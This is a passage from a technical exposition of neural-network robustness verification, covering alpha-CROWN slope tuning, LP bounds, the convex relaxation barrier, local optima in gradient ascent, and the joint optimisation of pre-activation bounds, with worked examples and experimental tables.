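Most verifiers meet the condition automatically. The line αz ≤ y follows from y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, so any limit that backward propagation derives from the earlier lines also follows from the earlier triangles. Limits from interval arithmetic also meet the condition, because a triangle implies 0 ≤ y ≤ u. Therefore, α-CROWN can in principle attain the LP bound when it takes its limits from these two methods. The next section discusses whether gradient ascent finds the right slopes.

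The condition can fail when the pre-activation bounds come from a stronger method. For their small fully connected MNIST networks, Wang and colleagues computed some of these bounds by mixed-integer programming, an exact method that represents each neuron's on or off state by an integer variable. They report that the tighter bounds helped, which is plausible because the chords move closer to the ReLUs. But a plain backward pass may not make full use of such bounds.

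### One pass is exact for one set of lines

Theorem 1 of Lyu and colleagues, the optimality result from the previous section, concerns a single backward pass with no tuning. If the pass uses one line per side and uses the lines self-consistently, it solves the linear program built from them, even though that program also includes the limits l ≤ z ≤ u as explicit constraints.

When each neuron has only two bounding lines, the sign of w determines which one the optimum uses, whatever the value of z. The substitution in the backward pass is therefore exact, and a solver cannot improve the result. The triangle has two lower constraints, which together form the boundary max(0, z), and which one is tighter depends on z. A single backward pass can use only one of them per neuron, and that line must be chosen before the minimising input is known.

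Self-consistency makes the limits redundant. If l and u come from the same lines as the final bound, those lines already imply l ≤ z ≤ u, so ignoring the limits during the pass does not loosen the bound. Lyu and colleagues observed that CROWN and the linear program can give different bounds for the same lines when self-consistency fails. The calculation with −ReLU(z) is an example, because its limit of 0.5 does not come from the earlier lines.

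Tuning the output slopes while l and u stay fixed also breaks self-consistency, because l and u were computed with the old slopes. A single pass of α-CROWN may therefore give a looser bound than the linear program built from the same lines. The best bound that tuning can reach is no lower, since the argument for the LP bound requires only that the triangles imply l and u, and the triangles are at least as tight as any of the lines.

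A second theorem in the same paper shows that, under self-consistency, replacing a line with one that is tighter throughout the interval from l to u never loosens the final bound, because it only removes points from the linear program. Without self-consistency, the same replacement can loosen the bound. The theorem does not help in choosing α. Among lines with slopes between 0 and 1, a steeper line is higher for positive z and lower for negative z, so no slope is tighter than another throughout the interval, and a search over slopes is necessary.

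### The convex relaxation barrier

Even the LP bound can be far from the true minimum or maximum. In an example from Singh and colleagues, the function is ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), with both inputs in [−1, 1]. Its true maximum is 2, but backward propagation gave an upper bound of 3. The linear program also gives 3, because at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 both ReLUs receive 1, and the triangle relaxation allows each to output up to 1.5. Optimising the slopes cannot help, because an upper bound on this sum uses only the chords.

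The loss arises because each triangle describes its neuron separately. The chord is exact only at the ends of the interval, where the neuron receives −2 or 2. The two neurons cannot both receive 2, since that would require x1 = 2, but neither triangle includes this constraint.

Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. It applies to every method that relaxes each neuron separately, including Fast-Lin, DeepPoly and CROWN, even when the slopes are optimised. Salman and colleagues also proved that taking the dual of the exact problem gives the same bound as relaxing the ReLUs first and then taking the dual, so it does not avoid the barrier. The bounds match because, for fixed multipliers, the Lagrangian is linear in each pair (z, y), and a linear function has the same minimum over the ReLU's graph as over the graph's convex hull, the triangle.

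"A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks" compares three algorithms to measure how much the barrier matters in practice. LP-GREEDY is Wong and Kolter's backward pass. LP-LAST takes its pre-activation bounds from such passes but solves the final linear program exactly, so it computes the LP bound. LP-ALL also solves linear programs for the pre-activation bounds of every hidden neuron, layer by layer, which gives the tightest pre-activation bounds that the triangle relaxation can provide.

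LP-ALL is far too slow for everyday use. Ten images and a network with 10,000 neurons require an estimated 100,000 linear programs, which would take around 11 days at ten seconds each. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 machines and used more than 22 years of processor time in total.

The first experiment measured robust error on the MNIST test set, which is the share of images that the network misclassifies either unchanged or after some change of at most ε to each pixel. The share of images that a verifier cannot certify is an upper limit on the robust error. The table shows results for a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, trained in three ways. The exact solver used mixed-integer programming with a time limit of an hour. Where it ran out of time on some images, the table gives a range.

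| Training | ε | Robust error, exact solver (%) | Upper limit, LP-ALL (%) | Upper limit, LP-GREEDY (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 10.16 to 13.48 | 26.41 | 35.11 |
| Normal | 0.03 | 20.43 to 48.67 | 65.70 | 75.85 |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 16.25 to 34.37 | 61.59 | 71.34 |
| With Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.1 | 14.45 | 17.24 | 18.32 |
| With Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.3 | 59.85 | 60.17 | 66.85 |

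In the first row, at most 13.48 per cent of the images are vulnerable, but LP-ALL fails to certify 26.41 per cent. So on at least 12.9 per cent of the images, the network is robust but no choice of slopes can prove it. Also tuning the slopes used to compute the pre-activation bounds would not help, because LP-ALL already uses the tightest bounds that such tuning could produce.

In the same row, LP-ALL certifies a further 8.7 per cent of all images, which is more than a third of the gap between LP-GREEDY and the exact solver. Salman and colleagues conclude that solving the relaxation exactly does not bring a significant improvement, which is fair to the gap that remains but understates this gain. Not all of the gain is available to α-CROWN, because it usually starts from CROWN's slopes, which generally give tighter bounds than Fast-Lin's. LP-GREEDY gives the same bounds as Fast-Lin.

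The barrier is much lower for networks trained with Wong and Kolter's bound as part of the objective. In the last row, LP-ALL comes within 0.32 percentage points of the exact answer, although that network fails on well over half of the images.

In the second experiment, they searched for the largest ε at which each algorithm could still certify an image, using ten images from MNIST and ten from CIFAR-10. They also ran PGD, an attack that follows gradients to look for a misclassified input, and recorded the smallest ε at which it succeeded. On a small, normally trained convolutional network for MNIST, the average certified ε was 0.0150 with LP-GREEDY, 0.0163 with LP-LAST and 0.0189 with LP-ALL. The corresponding figure for PGD was 0.0527. Solving the final program exactly raised the certified ε by about 9 per cent, and better pre-activation bounds raised it by another 16 per cent, but it was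 still little more than a third of the attack's ε.

The median gap between LP-ALL and the attack ranged from 33 to 79 per cent of the attack's ε for the normally and adversarially trained MNIST networks, from 18 to 31 per cent for the MNIST networks trained with Wong and Kolter's bound, and from 25 to 52 per cent for the CIFAR-10 networks.

These percentages are less reliable than the robust errors. The attack may miss the smallest harmful change, in which case part of the gap comes from the attack rather than the relaxation. The searches with LP-LAST and LP-ALL also stopped at a tolerance of 5 per cent of LP-GREEDY's value. Several of the reported improvements are exactly 5 per cent, so small differences between the algorithms mean little. The robust errors show the same barrier without depending on an attack or a search over ε.

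### Three meanings of "global optimum"

A statement that slope tuning does or does not find the global optimum can refer to any of three numbers.

- **The LP bound for fixed pre-activation bounds** is the best that the output slopes can achieve while l and u stay as they are. LP-LAST computes it.
- **The best jointly optimised bound** is what a verifier could reach if it also tuned the slopes behind l and u. If every neuron's limits have their own slopes, this is the number that LP-ALL computes.
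- **The true minimum** is the smallest output of the network itself. Reaching it generally requires tighter relaxations or branch and bound.

If all the limits come from backward propagation, the numbers are in ascending order:

tuned bound ≤ LP bound ≤ best jointly optimised bound ≤ true minimum.

More gradient steps or a better starting point can improve the tuned bound only if it is below the LP bound. If the two are equal, the verifier has to tighten the pre-activation bounds, and if that is not enough, it has to go beyond relaxing one neuron at a time.

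On the example network, the LP bound, the best jointly optimised bound and the true minimum are all 0.1. When gradient ascent starts from CROWN's slopes on this network and never reaches a positive bound, the cause is therefore neither the relaxation nor the pre-activation bounds.

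## Why gradient ascent can stop at a local optimum

On the example network, the best slopes prove a bound of 0.1, but gradient ascent from CROWN's slopes never gets above −0.15. This happens because the bound F(α) is not a concave function of the slopes. Every local maximum of a concave function is also a global maximum, so gradient ascent with suitable steps always reaches the highest value. The dual problem behind F is concave in its multipliers, but writing the multipliers as slopes can destroy this concavity when the network has more than one hidden layer.

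### One hidden layer

In a network with one hidden layer, the coefficient w of each neuron is a weight of the output layer, so it does not depend on the slopes. The values entering the neurons do not depend on the slopes either. For a fixed input x, the backward pass therefore gives an expression that is linear in the slopes. F(α) is the minimum of this expression over all x in C, and a minimum of linear functions is concave.

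Every local optimum is therefore global, and its value equals the LP bound by the duality result of the previous section. Joint optimisation cannot improve this bound, because the limits of the first hidden layer are exact and do not depend on any slopes. The earlier example, ReLU(x) − x/2, is a network of this kind. Gradient ascent converges to the optimum if its step sizes shrink to 0 slowly enough that their sum is infinite, by the standard convergence theorem for concave functions.

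### Slopes of successive layers multiply

With more hidden layers, w depends on the slopes too. *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (2020) writes w as a product of weight matrices and diagonal matrices, where the diagonal matrices hold the slopes of the lines in the later layers. The bound therefore contains products such as α1·α2, and a product of two variables is neither concave nor convex.

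A test on the example network confirms this. The slopes α1 = 0, α2 = 1 give a bound of 0.1, and α1 = 1, α2 = 1/2 give −0.15. If the bound were a concave function of the slopes, its value halfway between them, at α1 = 1/2, α2 = 3/4, would be at least their average, −0.025, but it is −0.15.

The order in which a verifier optimises the slopes also matters. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, write α-CROWN as a recursion over layers. Let φ_k(c) be the certified lower bound on a weighted sum of layer k's outputs, with weights c. Then

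φ_k(c) = max over α of [φ_{k−1}(Wᵀg(α)) + b·g(α) + h(α)],

where W and b are the layer's weights and biases, and g(α) and h(α) are the coefficients and the constant that remain after relaxing its ReLUs. The slopes of layer k enter through g(α), which sets the weights passed to layer k − 1.

If this recursion is carried out exactly, it can't get stuck at a local optimum that isn't global, provided that the pre-activation bounds follow from the earlier triangles. If the earlier slopes are optimal for every c, φ_{k−1}(c) is the optimal value of a linear program with c as its objective, and this value is concave in c. Since g and h are linear in α, each maximisation is then a concave problem. On the example network, the best α1 is 0 for any α2, which leaves −0.4 + α2/2, and this increases linearly to 0.1 at α2 = 1. But carrying out the recursion exactly would mean solving the whole problem for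 the earlier layers again at every trial value of the later slopes. In practice, verifiers adjust all the slopes at once, and the combined problem is not concave.

A slope also receives no gradient when its neuron's coefficient is negative or 0, so ascent leaves it at its starting value. A change in another layer may later turn the coefficient positive, and the slope then enters the bound with that untuned value.

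The literature describes the problem as non-convex, the usual term for maximising an objective that is not concave. Lyu and colleagues state this for networks with more than two layers and give the proof in an appendix that they released with FROWN's code. If the output counts as a layer, a two-layer network has one hidden layer, so their condition is consistent with the concave case above. LeCates and Wu also call the search over α non-convex. Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham (2025), in *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification*, write that stacking tunable dual variables, as α,β-CROWN does, can lead to a "formally nonconvex" problem.

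*Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) limits gradient search to networks with one hidden layer because of the same difficulty, and uses a fixed rule for each neuron in deeper networks. It also cites experiments in which FROWN's search did not always certify larger regions than fixed rules did. Local optima may be part of the reason, but the methods also use different lines and starting points, so we can't tell from this comparison.

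### The ridge in the example network

On the example network, the bound is −0.4 + α2/2 as long as α2 is at most 1/2. Above that, the formula given earlier can be rewritten as

F = −0.15 − (α1 − 1/2)(α2 − 1/2).

When α1 is greater than 1/2, raising α2 from 0 to 1/2 increases the bound from −0.4 to −0.15. Beyond α2 = 1/2 the product is positive, so the bound falls. Changing α1 as well does not help as long as it stays above 1/2. Every point with α2 = 1/2 and α1 > 1/2 is therefore a local optimum, and together these points form a flat ridge where the bound is −0.15. This is 0.25 below the bound of 0.1 at α1 = 0, α2 = 1.

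The multipliers of the dual problem explain the ridge. Let γ1 and γ2 be the weights that the proof puts on the constraint y ≥ z at the inner and outer neurons. The outer neuron has coefficient 1, so γ2 = α2. The inner neuron has coefficient α2 − 1/2, so γ1 = α1(α2 − 1/2) if this is positive and γ1 = 0 otherwise. In both cases

F = −0.4 + γ2/2 − γ1,

which is linear. The whole ridge is a single point in these variables, γ1 = 0 and γ2 = 1/2, because α1 makes no difference when the inner coefficient is 0.

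From that point, raising γ2 while leaving γ1 at 0 would increase the bound. Gradient ascent on the slopes cannot do this when α1 is large. If it raises α2 by a small amount t, γ1 rises by α1·t and the bound changes by t/2 − α1·t, which is negative when α1 > 1/2. Lowering α1 first would avoid this decrease, but at α2 = 1/2 the bound's derivative with respect to α1 is 0, so gradient ascent leaves α1 unchanged.

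Optimising the multipliers directly would avoid this problem but would make the constraints harder to handle. A slope only has to stay between 0 and 1, so clipping it to that range is enough, whereas the multiplier γ1 has to stay between 0 and the neuron's coefficient, which depends on the multipliers of later layers.

The choice of variables also affects searches on networks with other activation functions. In *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026) restrict each slope to a range derived from the convex hull of the activation's graph and then transform the parameter. They report that this significantly improves the convergence of the bound, and that in some cases the bound does not converge without it.

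### What step size and starting point change

Suppose the search starts at α1 = 1, α2 = 0 with a step size of 0.5. The derivative for α2 is 1/2, so α2 goes to 0.25 and then to 0.5, and the bound rises from −0.4 to −0.275 and then to −0.15. The inner neuron's coefficient is now exactly 0. Wang and colleagues use the lower line in this case, which gives α2 a derivative of 1/2 − α1 = −1/2 and takes it back to 0.25. The derivative for α1 is 0. From then on, α2 alternates between 0.25 and 0.5, and the best bound stays at −0.15.

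The outcome of this run depends on the convention at 0. A program that used the chord there would compute the same bound but get a derivative of +1/2, so α2 would continue to 0.75. At that value, the derivative with respect to α1 is negative, so α1 begins to fall. That run reaches 0.1 after 17 steps.

A step size of 0.3 also gets past the ridge. The choice of convention makes no difference here because α2 never lands exactly on 1/2. The search repeatedly overshoots the ridge from below, and each time it is on the far side, it lowers α1 a little before falling back.

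| Steps taken | α1 | α2 | Certified bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.45 | −0.175 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.45 | −0.175 |
| 20 | 0.783 | 0.591 | −0.176 |
| 40 | 0.531 | 0.643 | −0.155 |
| 41 | 0.489 | 0.634 | −0.148 |
| 48 | 0.049 | 0.961 | 0.058 |

During the first 40 steps, the best bound never exceeds −0.15, so the search appears to have converged. After 41 steps, α1 is below 1/2, and raising α2 now raises the bound. The property is proved after 48 steps. With the limit of 20 iterations that LeCates and Wu used, the verifier would return about −0.152. The 100 steps that Xu and colleagues took for their initial bound would be enough to prove the property.

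Shrinking the steps quickly prevents this escape. Smaller steps help a search settle on a peak, but it may not be the highest one. Suppose the step size starts at 0.3 and falls by 10% after every iteration, so the step sizes add up to 3. While α1 is above 1/2, α2 never rises above 0.65, because a step from below the ridge adds at most 0.15. Each step lowers α1 by the step size times (α2 − 1/2), so the total reduction is at most 3 × 0.15 = 0.45. α1 therefore stays at 0.55 or more, and the bound never exceeds −0.15.

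CROWN's starting point, α1 = α2 = 1, leads to a different kind of failure. Both slopes have the same derivative, so they remain equal. With a step size of 0.5, each slope's distance d from 1/2 halves at every step. The bound is −0.15 − d², so it rises at every step, from −0.4 through −0.213, −0.166 and −0.154 towards −0.15.

This run converges to α1 = α2 = 1/2, which is a saddle point rather than a local optimum. All the derivatives are 0 there, but lowering α1 and raising α2 by the same small amount t would add t² to the bound. The run approaches the saddle along the one direction that leads straight to it. If the search starts from slightly unequal values, α1 = 0.99 and α2 = 1, it turns away from the saddle and proves the property after 11 steps with a bound of 0.037. It would still fail under a limit of 10 steps, the most that Xu and colleagues allowed for each case in branch and bound,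 because the bound after 10 steps is −0.067.

With very small steps, the result depends only on the starting point. The search fails from every point in the region where α1 > 1/2 and α2 ≤ α1, which covers three eighths of the square of possible slopes. CROWN's starting point is on the edge of this region, while DeepPoly's, α1 = α2 = 0, is outside it.

If the bound is disappointing, it makes sense to run the search again from different slopes, or with larger steps early on, and keep the highest bound. On this network, the chance that five random starts with very small steps all fail is less than 1 per cent. That figure can't be extrapolated to networks with thousands of slopes, and each restart takes as long as the original run.

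### A theorem about a related problem

*An efficient nonconvex reformulation of stagewise convex optimization problems* (Bunel, Hinder and colleagues, 2020) contains a landscape theorem for a closely related problem, which shows that most stationary points are harmless. The problems in the paper have variables that come in a fixed order. Each variable z_i must lie between a convex lower limit μ_i and a concave upper limit η_i, both of which may depend on the input s and on earlier variables. The linear program with triangle relaxations has this form, where z_i is the output of a neuron, μ_i is the ReLU and η_i is the chord.

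They replace each z_i with a number θ_i between 0 and 1:

z_i = (1 − θ_i)μ_i + θ_i·η_i.

Given s and all the θ_i, a forward pass computes every z_i, and the result always satisfies the constraints. The search can therefore use projected gradient descent with clipping, whereas projecting onto the original constraints would generally require running a slow solver at every iteration. When every θ_i is 0, the forward pass is the network itself, and the search is an ordinary gradient attack on it. Other values let the search move each neuron's output upwards inside its triangle.

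The new problem is non-convex because the θ of one layer multiplies quantities that depend on the θ of earlier layers. Bunel and colleagues prove that it still has the same global optimum as the original (Theorem 1), and that a stationary point can fail to be a global optimum only if it is degenerate. A point is degenerate if, for some variable z_i, the two limits coincide and θ_i has the wrong value. The right value depends on y_i, the derivative of the objective with respect to z_i. It is 0 if y_i is positive, because a smaller z_i is then better, and 1 if y_i is negative.

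Their example has one input s between −1 and 1 and one variable z between s² − 1 and 1 − s², and the aim is to minimise z. The answer is −1, at s = 0. In the new variables, the objective is

(1 − 2θ)(s² − 1).

At s = 1 both limits are 0, so z = 0 for any θ. If θ is greater than 1/2, the objective is positive at all nearby values of s inside the interval, so descent stays at s = 1, where the objective is 0. The same thing happens at the ridge of the example network, where a parameter has no effect at the point itself but its value prevents the search from leaving.

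Theorem 2 bounds the number of steps when the search keeps away from degenerate points. It measures progress by the duality gap, the difference between the current value and a proven lower bound on the optimum. If no variable on the wrong side ever has limits within γ of each other, projected gradient descent brings the gap below ε in at most

1 + 2Δ/L + L(D√2 + 2c/γ)²/ε

iterations. Here Δ is the gap at the start, D is the diameter of the input region, L measures how fast the gradient can change, and c limits how far apart μ and η and their gradients can be. Bunel and colleagues warn that L can be extremely large. In one of their examples it is 4^n for a chain of n variables, although each step of the chain is well behaved.

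For degenerate points, they add an escape step that goes through the variables from last to first and sets θ_i to its right value wherever the limits coincide. This leaves every z_i unchanged, but the gradient now leads away from the degenerate point. In the small example, θ becomes 0 and descent moves s towards the middle. The backward order is necessary because changing a later θ can alter the derivatives y_i of earlier variables. The step takes about as long as computing one gradient.

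A search could also approach a local minimum without reaching it. The limits are then close together but not equal, and changing θ_i does alter z_i. The modified descent for this case is more complicated. Theorem 3 guarantees a gap below ε after at most C/ε³ + 1 gradient computations, where the constant C depends on the problem and may again be very large.

These results assume smooth limits, so they do not cover the ReLU, which has a kink. Bunel and colleagues suggest replacing functions like this with smooth approximations, but their experiments include both ReLU networks and networks with SoftPlus, a smooth version of the ReLU.

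The networks were CIFAR-10 image classifiers with 100, 8,308 and 46,912 hidden units, all trained on adversarial examples. The search used the simple version of the descent, with momentum and a line search but no escape step. It stopped after 50 iterations, or earlier if the duality gap fell below 1 per cent of the value.

| Network | Reached the 1% gap, ReLU | Average iterations, ReLU | Reached the 1% gap, SoftPlus | Average iterations, SoftPlus |
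|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units | 73% | 18 | 100% | 4 |
| 8,308 units | 97% | 9 | 100% | 7 |
| 46,912 units | 100% | 5 | 59% | 25 |

A small duality gap proves that the search is close to the global optimum, so local minima did no harm in those runs. The other runs may have been stuck at a local minimum or still converging slowly. On the largest SoftPlus network, Bunel and colleagues also tracked how close each neuron came to the corners of its relaxation, the only places where the limits can meet. The distance stayed above 0 throughout, which they give as the reason the simple descent was enough.

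The search was 3 to 50 times faster than DeepVerify, an earlier method that optimises Lagrange multipliers, and its bounds were always tighter. On the smallest ReLU network, its average bound was 5.68, compared with 13.7 for DeepVerify (lower is better). Two general-purpose convex solvers took about 13 and 170 seconds per bound on that network and were too slow for the larger ones. On the largest ReLU network, the search's average bound was about 1.5 million. The search had come within 1 per cent of the relaxation's optimum, but the relaxation itself was far too loose to be useful.

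### What carries over to the slopes

Chevalier and colleagues cite this work as showing that spurious local minima are very rare in problems of this kind. They then use gradient ascent on the slopes of sigmoid relaxations and report that it converges smoothly to what "appears to be a global maximum". The theorem does not cover their search or α-CROWN's, because its variables θ are primal. They specify a point inside the relaxed network, while the slopes determine a proof about all such points. Smooth convergence is also weak evidence of a global maximum, since the run from α1 = α2 = 1 converges smoothly to a value 0.25 below the optimum.

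The two searches also approach the LP bound from opposite sides. Every value in the search over θ is at or above the LP bound, so certifying a bound requires converting the derivatives y_i into a dual bound. Every value of F(α) is a certified bound without this step. However, Bunel and colleagues' method produces numbers on both sides of the optimum, so users can tell from a persistent gap that the search has not finished. α-CROWN produces only the lower number, so when it stops improving, users can't tell whether it has reached the LP bound or a ridge.

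The theorem appears to have no published equivalent for slopes. However, part of such a result can be derived from the dual problem if the pre-activation bounds are fixed and follow from the triangles of earlier layers. The best slopes attain the LP bound under this same condition.

At a local optimum of F where no unstable neuron has a coefficient of exactly 0, small changes to the slopes don't change the signs of these coefficients. The multipliers γ = αw can then replace the slopes as variables. The final coefficients a and the constant c are linear in γ, so the bound is concave in γ. The local optimum is therefore the best point among all settings with the same signs.

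This local optimum is also the best overall. Suppose some other multipliers gave a higher dual bound. Since the dual problem is concave, mixing a small share of them into the current ones would raise the bound. The mixture might put weight on both the chord and the lower constraints of a neuron, which no slope can represent. But one can cancel the overlap without lowering the bound, because the earlier triangles imply l ≤ z ≤ u and the earlier multipliers can absorb the change. The result corresponds to nearby slopes that give a higher bound, which contradicts local optimality.

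So a local optimum can be below the LP bound only if at least one unstable neuron has a coefficient of exactly 0, as on the ridge. Ascent often stops at such points because the bound has kinks exactly where coefficients change sign. On the example network, three eighths of all starting points lead to a kink where ascent gets stuck when the steps are small.

The argument also suggests a counterpart to the escape step. Changing a slope whose coefficient is 0 doesn't affect the current bound, so the verifier can reset that slope to the value that would be best if the coefficient became positive. This value is 0 if the estimated value entering the neuron at the minimising input is negative, and 1 if it is positive. On the ridge, the minimising input is x = −1 and the inner neuron receives −1, so α1 becomes 0. Two more steps of size 0.5 then take α2 from 0.5 to 1 and the bound to 0.1.

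This rule would need refinement in a large network. Several inputs may minimise the bound at once and require different slopes. A search that steps back and forth across a ridge also rarely lands on a coefficient of exactly 0, so the verifier would have to reset slopes whose coefficients are close to 0, and that can lower the current bound. Keeping the best value found so far would at least ensure that a reset doesn't leave the verifier with a worse bound than it already had.

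## Optimising the pre-activation bounds together with the output bound

With fixed pre-activation bounds l and u, the certified bound cannot exceed the LP bound computed from them. A verifier can raise that ceiling by tightening l and u. α-CROWN computes l and u using backward passes that have their own slopes, so gradient ascent can tune these slopes along with those for the output bound, which is called joint optimisation.

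### How l and u affect the output bound

The pre-activation bounds l and u determine whether a neuron is unstable. If it is, they also determine the slope u/(u − l) and intercept −ul/(u − l) of its chord. The lower line αz does not depend on l or u, so as long as the neuron stays unstable, they matter only when its coefficient is negative and the backward pass uses the chord.

At a value z, the chord has height h = u(z − l)/(u − l). Its derivatives are

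∂h/∂l = −u(u − z)/(u − l)² and ∂h/∂u = −l(z − l)/(u − l)².

For z between l and u, the chord's derivative with respect to l is at most 0 and its derivative with respect to u is at least 0, so raising l or lowering u brings the chord closer to the ReLU. The effect on the output bound is given by these derivatives multiplied by the neuron's coefficient w and evaluated at ẑ, the estimated value entering the neuron at the minimising input. Since w is negative, tighter limits raise the bound if ẑ lies between l and u. The pass does not enforce these limits, however, and when ẑ falls outside them, a tighter limit can lower the bound until the slopes adjust.

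### A network that needs tighter limits

Joint optimisation cannot improve on the LP bound in the running example, where that bound already equals the true minimum. A different small network shows the gain:

g(x) = z/2 − ReLU(z) + 0.2, where z = ReLU(x) − x/2 − 1/4 and x is in [−1, 1].

Since z equals |x|/2 − 1/4, it ranges from −1/4 to 1/4. The output is 0.2 − |z|/2, so the true minimum is 0.075 and the property g(x) ≥ 0 holds.

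The inner neuron now has two slopes, α′ for computing the lower limit of z and α for bounding g. The upper limit is 1/4 for any slopes, because that pass uses the inner neuron's chord. The lower limit is

l = −1/4 − |α′ − 1/2|.

CROWN and DeepPoly set α′ to 1 and 0 respectively, and both get l = −3/4.

| α′ | l | α | Certified bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.75 | 0 | −0.175 |
| 0 | −0.75 | 0.5 | −0.05 |
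| 0.5 | −0.25 | any | 0.075 |

The second row gives the best bound from tuning α alone, which equals the LP bound for l = −3/4. The bound in the third row equals the true minimum.

Gradient ascent finds this improvement using the chain rule. At α = α′ = 0, raising l increases the bound at a rate of 1/4, and raising α′ increases l at a rate of 1, so the bound's derivative with respect to α′ is 1/4. Its derivative with respect to α is also 1/4. With a step size of 1, the bound rises from −0.175 to −0.05 after one step and to 0.033 after two, which proves the property.

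### Why the result can exceed an LP bound

This is consistent with the duality result because joint optimisation changes the limits, which changes the linear program. In the example, the upper constraint on the outer neuron changes from y ≤ (z + 3/4)/4 to y ≤ (z + 1/4)/2, and the LP bound rises from −0.05 to 0.075. At every iteration, the certified bound is still at most the LP bound for that iteration's limits.

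A linear program cannot also treat l and u as variables. As Xu and colleagues point out, the problem would no longer be linear, because the chord's formula multiplies u by z and divides by u − l. In their plot of a 200-iteration run that tunes the limits, the bound starts well below the LP bound for CROWN's limits and soon overtakes it. A new linear program built from the tuned limits then gives a slightly tighter bound than the run itself.

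Claims that α-CROWN can be "tighter than LP" therefore refer to linear programs whose pre-activation bounds were computed by a fast method. Joint optimisation takes far less time than LP-ALL, which also solves linear programs for the pre-activation bounds, but it cannot give a tighter output bound.

### How many slopes there are

Wang and colleagues describe the full version of joint optimisation, in which each neuron has its own slopes for computing its limits, one set for l and another for u. If there are case splits, each neuron also has its own split multipliers. The verifier maximises the output bound over all of these variables at once.

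If layer k has s_k unstable neurons, each neuron in layer i has 2(s_1 + … + s_(i−1)) slopes for computing its limits. For L layers of about d neurons each, the total is of order L²d². Wang and colleagues consider this too many to optimise efficiently, so they let the neurons of a layer share slopes, which reduces the number to order L²d. Each layer still has its own slopes for every earlier layer. Xu and colleagues use a single set of slopes for all the limits and the output bound, which reduces the number further, to order Ld. In the earlier example with three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, sharing within layers cut six million slopes to 6,000. The version by Xu and colleagues needs 3,000, including those for the output.

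Sharing slopes makes the limits looser when neurons need different slopes, as ReLU(x) and ReLU(x) − x did in an earlier example. The output bound is a sensible objective for a shared slope because it gives more weight to the limits that matter for the property. Separate slopes remove the need to compromise between neurons. Tightening one neuron's limits then never loosens the LP bound, because the new triangle lies inside the old one.

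### More non-convexity, but the same soundness

Wang and colleagues describe the joint problem as non-convex. One reason is that slopes from successive layers still multiply each other. Another is that the slopes used to compute the pre-activation bounds l and u now appear in the denominator of the ratio u/(u − l).

The small network isolates this effect. Its bound is concave in α when l is fixed, but not in α′ when α is fixed at 1/2. The bound is −0.05 at α′ = 0 and 0.075 at α′ = 1/2, so concavity would require at least 0.0125 at α′ = 1/4, where the bound is only −0.008. The lack of concavity does no harm here, because the bound still rises all the way to α′ = 1/2. In a deeper network, the chord slopes also multiply the slopes and chord slopes of other layers, and ascent is not guaranteed to reach the best joint bound.

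Gradient-based optimisation can also leave pre-activation bounds untuned that would become useful later. If the coefficient of an unstable neuron is positive in every pass, no pass uses its chord, so the slopes that determine its pre-activation bounds receive no gradient. If the coefficient later turns negative, the pass has to use a chord built from these untuned bounds.

Optimising the pre-activation bounds is sound because the optimiser changes only the slopes, keeping them between 0 and 1, and a backward pass with those slopes then computes valid bounds l and u. Every chord and output bound built from them is therefore valid too. Bounds from different iterations are all valid, so a verifier can keep the tightest l and u for each neuron. Updating l directly with a gradient step would be unsound, because nothing would guarantee that the new value is still a lower bound.

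### Measured gains

Wang and colleagues compared joint optimisation without case splits to linear programs that used CROWN's pre-activation bounds. They tested seven convolutional networks on 200 images each. Inputs could change by up to 0.3 for the MNIST network and 2/255 for the six CIFAR-10 networks. The table gives the percentage of images certified.

| Network | CROWN | LP bound with CROWN's limits | Joint optimisation |
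|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-A-Adv | 1.0 | 3.5 | 14.0 |
| CIFAR CNN-B-Adv | 21.5 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| CIFAR CNN-B-Adv-4 | 43.5 | 45.0 | 45.0 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Adv | 35.5 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Adv-4 | 41.5 | 41.5 | 42.0 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Mix | 23.5 | 24.0 | 25.0 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Mix-4 | 38.0 | 38.5 | 38.5 |

Any gain over the middle column must come from tighter limits. The gain is 21 images on the MNIST network but only three across the six CIFAR networks. A likely reason is that the input region for MNIST is much larger, which leaves the untuned limits looser and gives tuning more to improve. Joint optimisation was also faster than the linear programs on every network. It took 2.7 seconds per image on MNIST, compared with 22, and between 1.6 and 5.5 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with between 119 and 1,570.

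In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues ran branch and bound with and without joint optimisation, tuning the slopes and split multipliers for the output in both cases. They used 100 properties for each of three CIFAR-10 networks, Base (3,172 ReLUs), Wide (6,244) and Deep (3,756), and a time limit of one hour.

| Network | Seconds, limits not tuned | Seconds, joint | Cases, limits not tuned | Cases, joint | Timeouts, both |
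|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 139.8 | 118.2 | 133,346 | 208,018 | 3% |
| Wide | 91.0 | 78.3 | 73,713 | 116,913 | 2% |
| Deep | 5.2 | 5.7 | 100 | 41 | 0% |

The average time fell by about 15 per cent on Base and 14 per cent on Wide, but timeouts hide most of the gain. If each timeout counts as a full hour, the three on Base add 108 seconds to both averages. The other 97 properties then averaged about 33 seconds without joint optimisation and 11 with it. Timeouts may also explain why the number of cases rose on Base and Wide, since a property that runs for the whole hour keeps generating cases. On Deep, which had no timeouts, the number of cases fell by more than half, but the properties were so easy that tuning the limits took more time than it saved.

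### Recomputing fewer limits

In these experiments, Wang and colleagues optimised the pre-activation bounds only once per property, before any splitting. Their program can repeat the optimisation for every subproblem created by a split, but they found this too slow. After a split, they update only the bounds of the split neuron. Each subproblem then has looser bounds than it could have, but the verifier gets through many more subproblems, which worked better overall for most of their networks.

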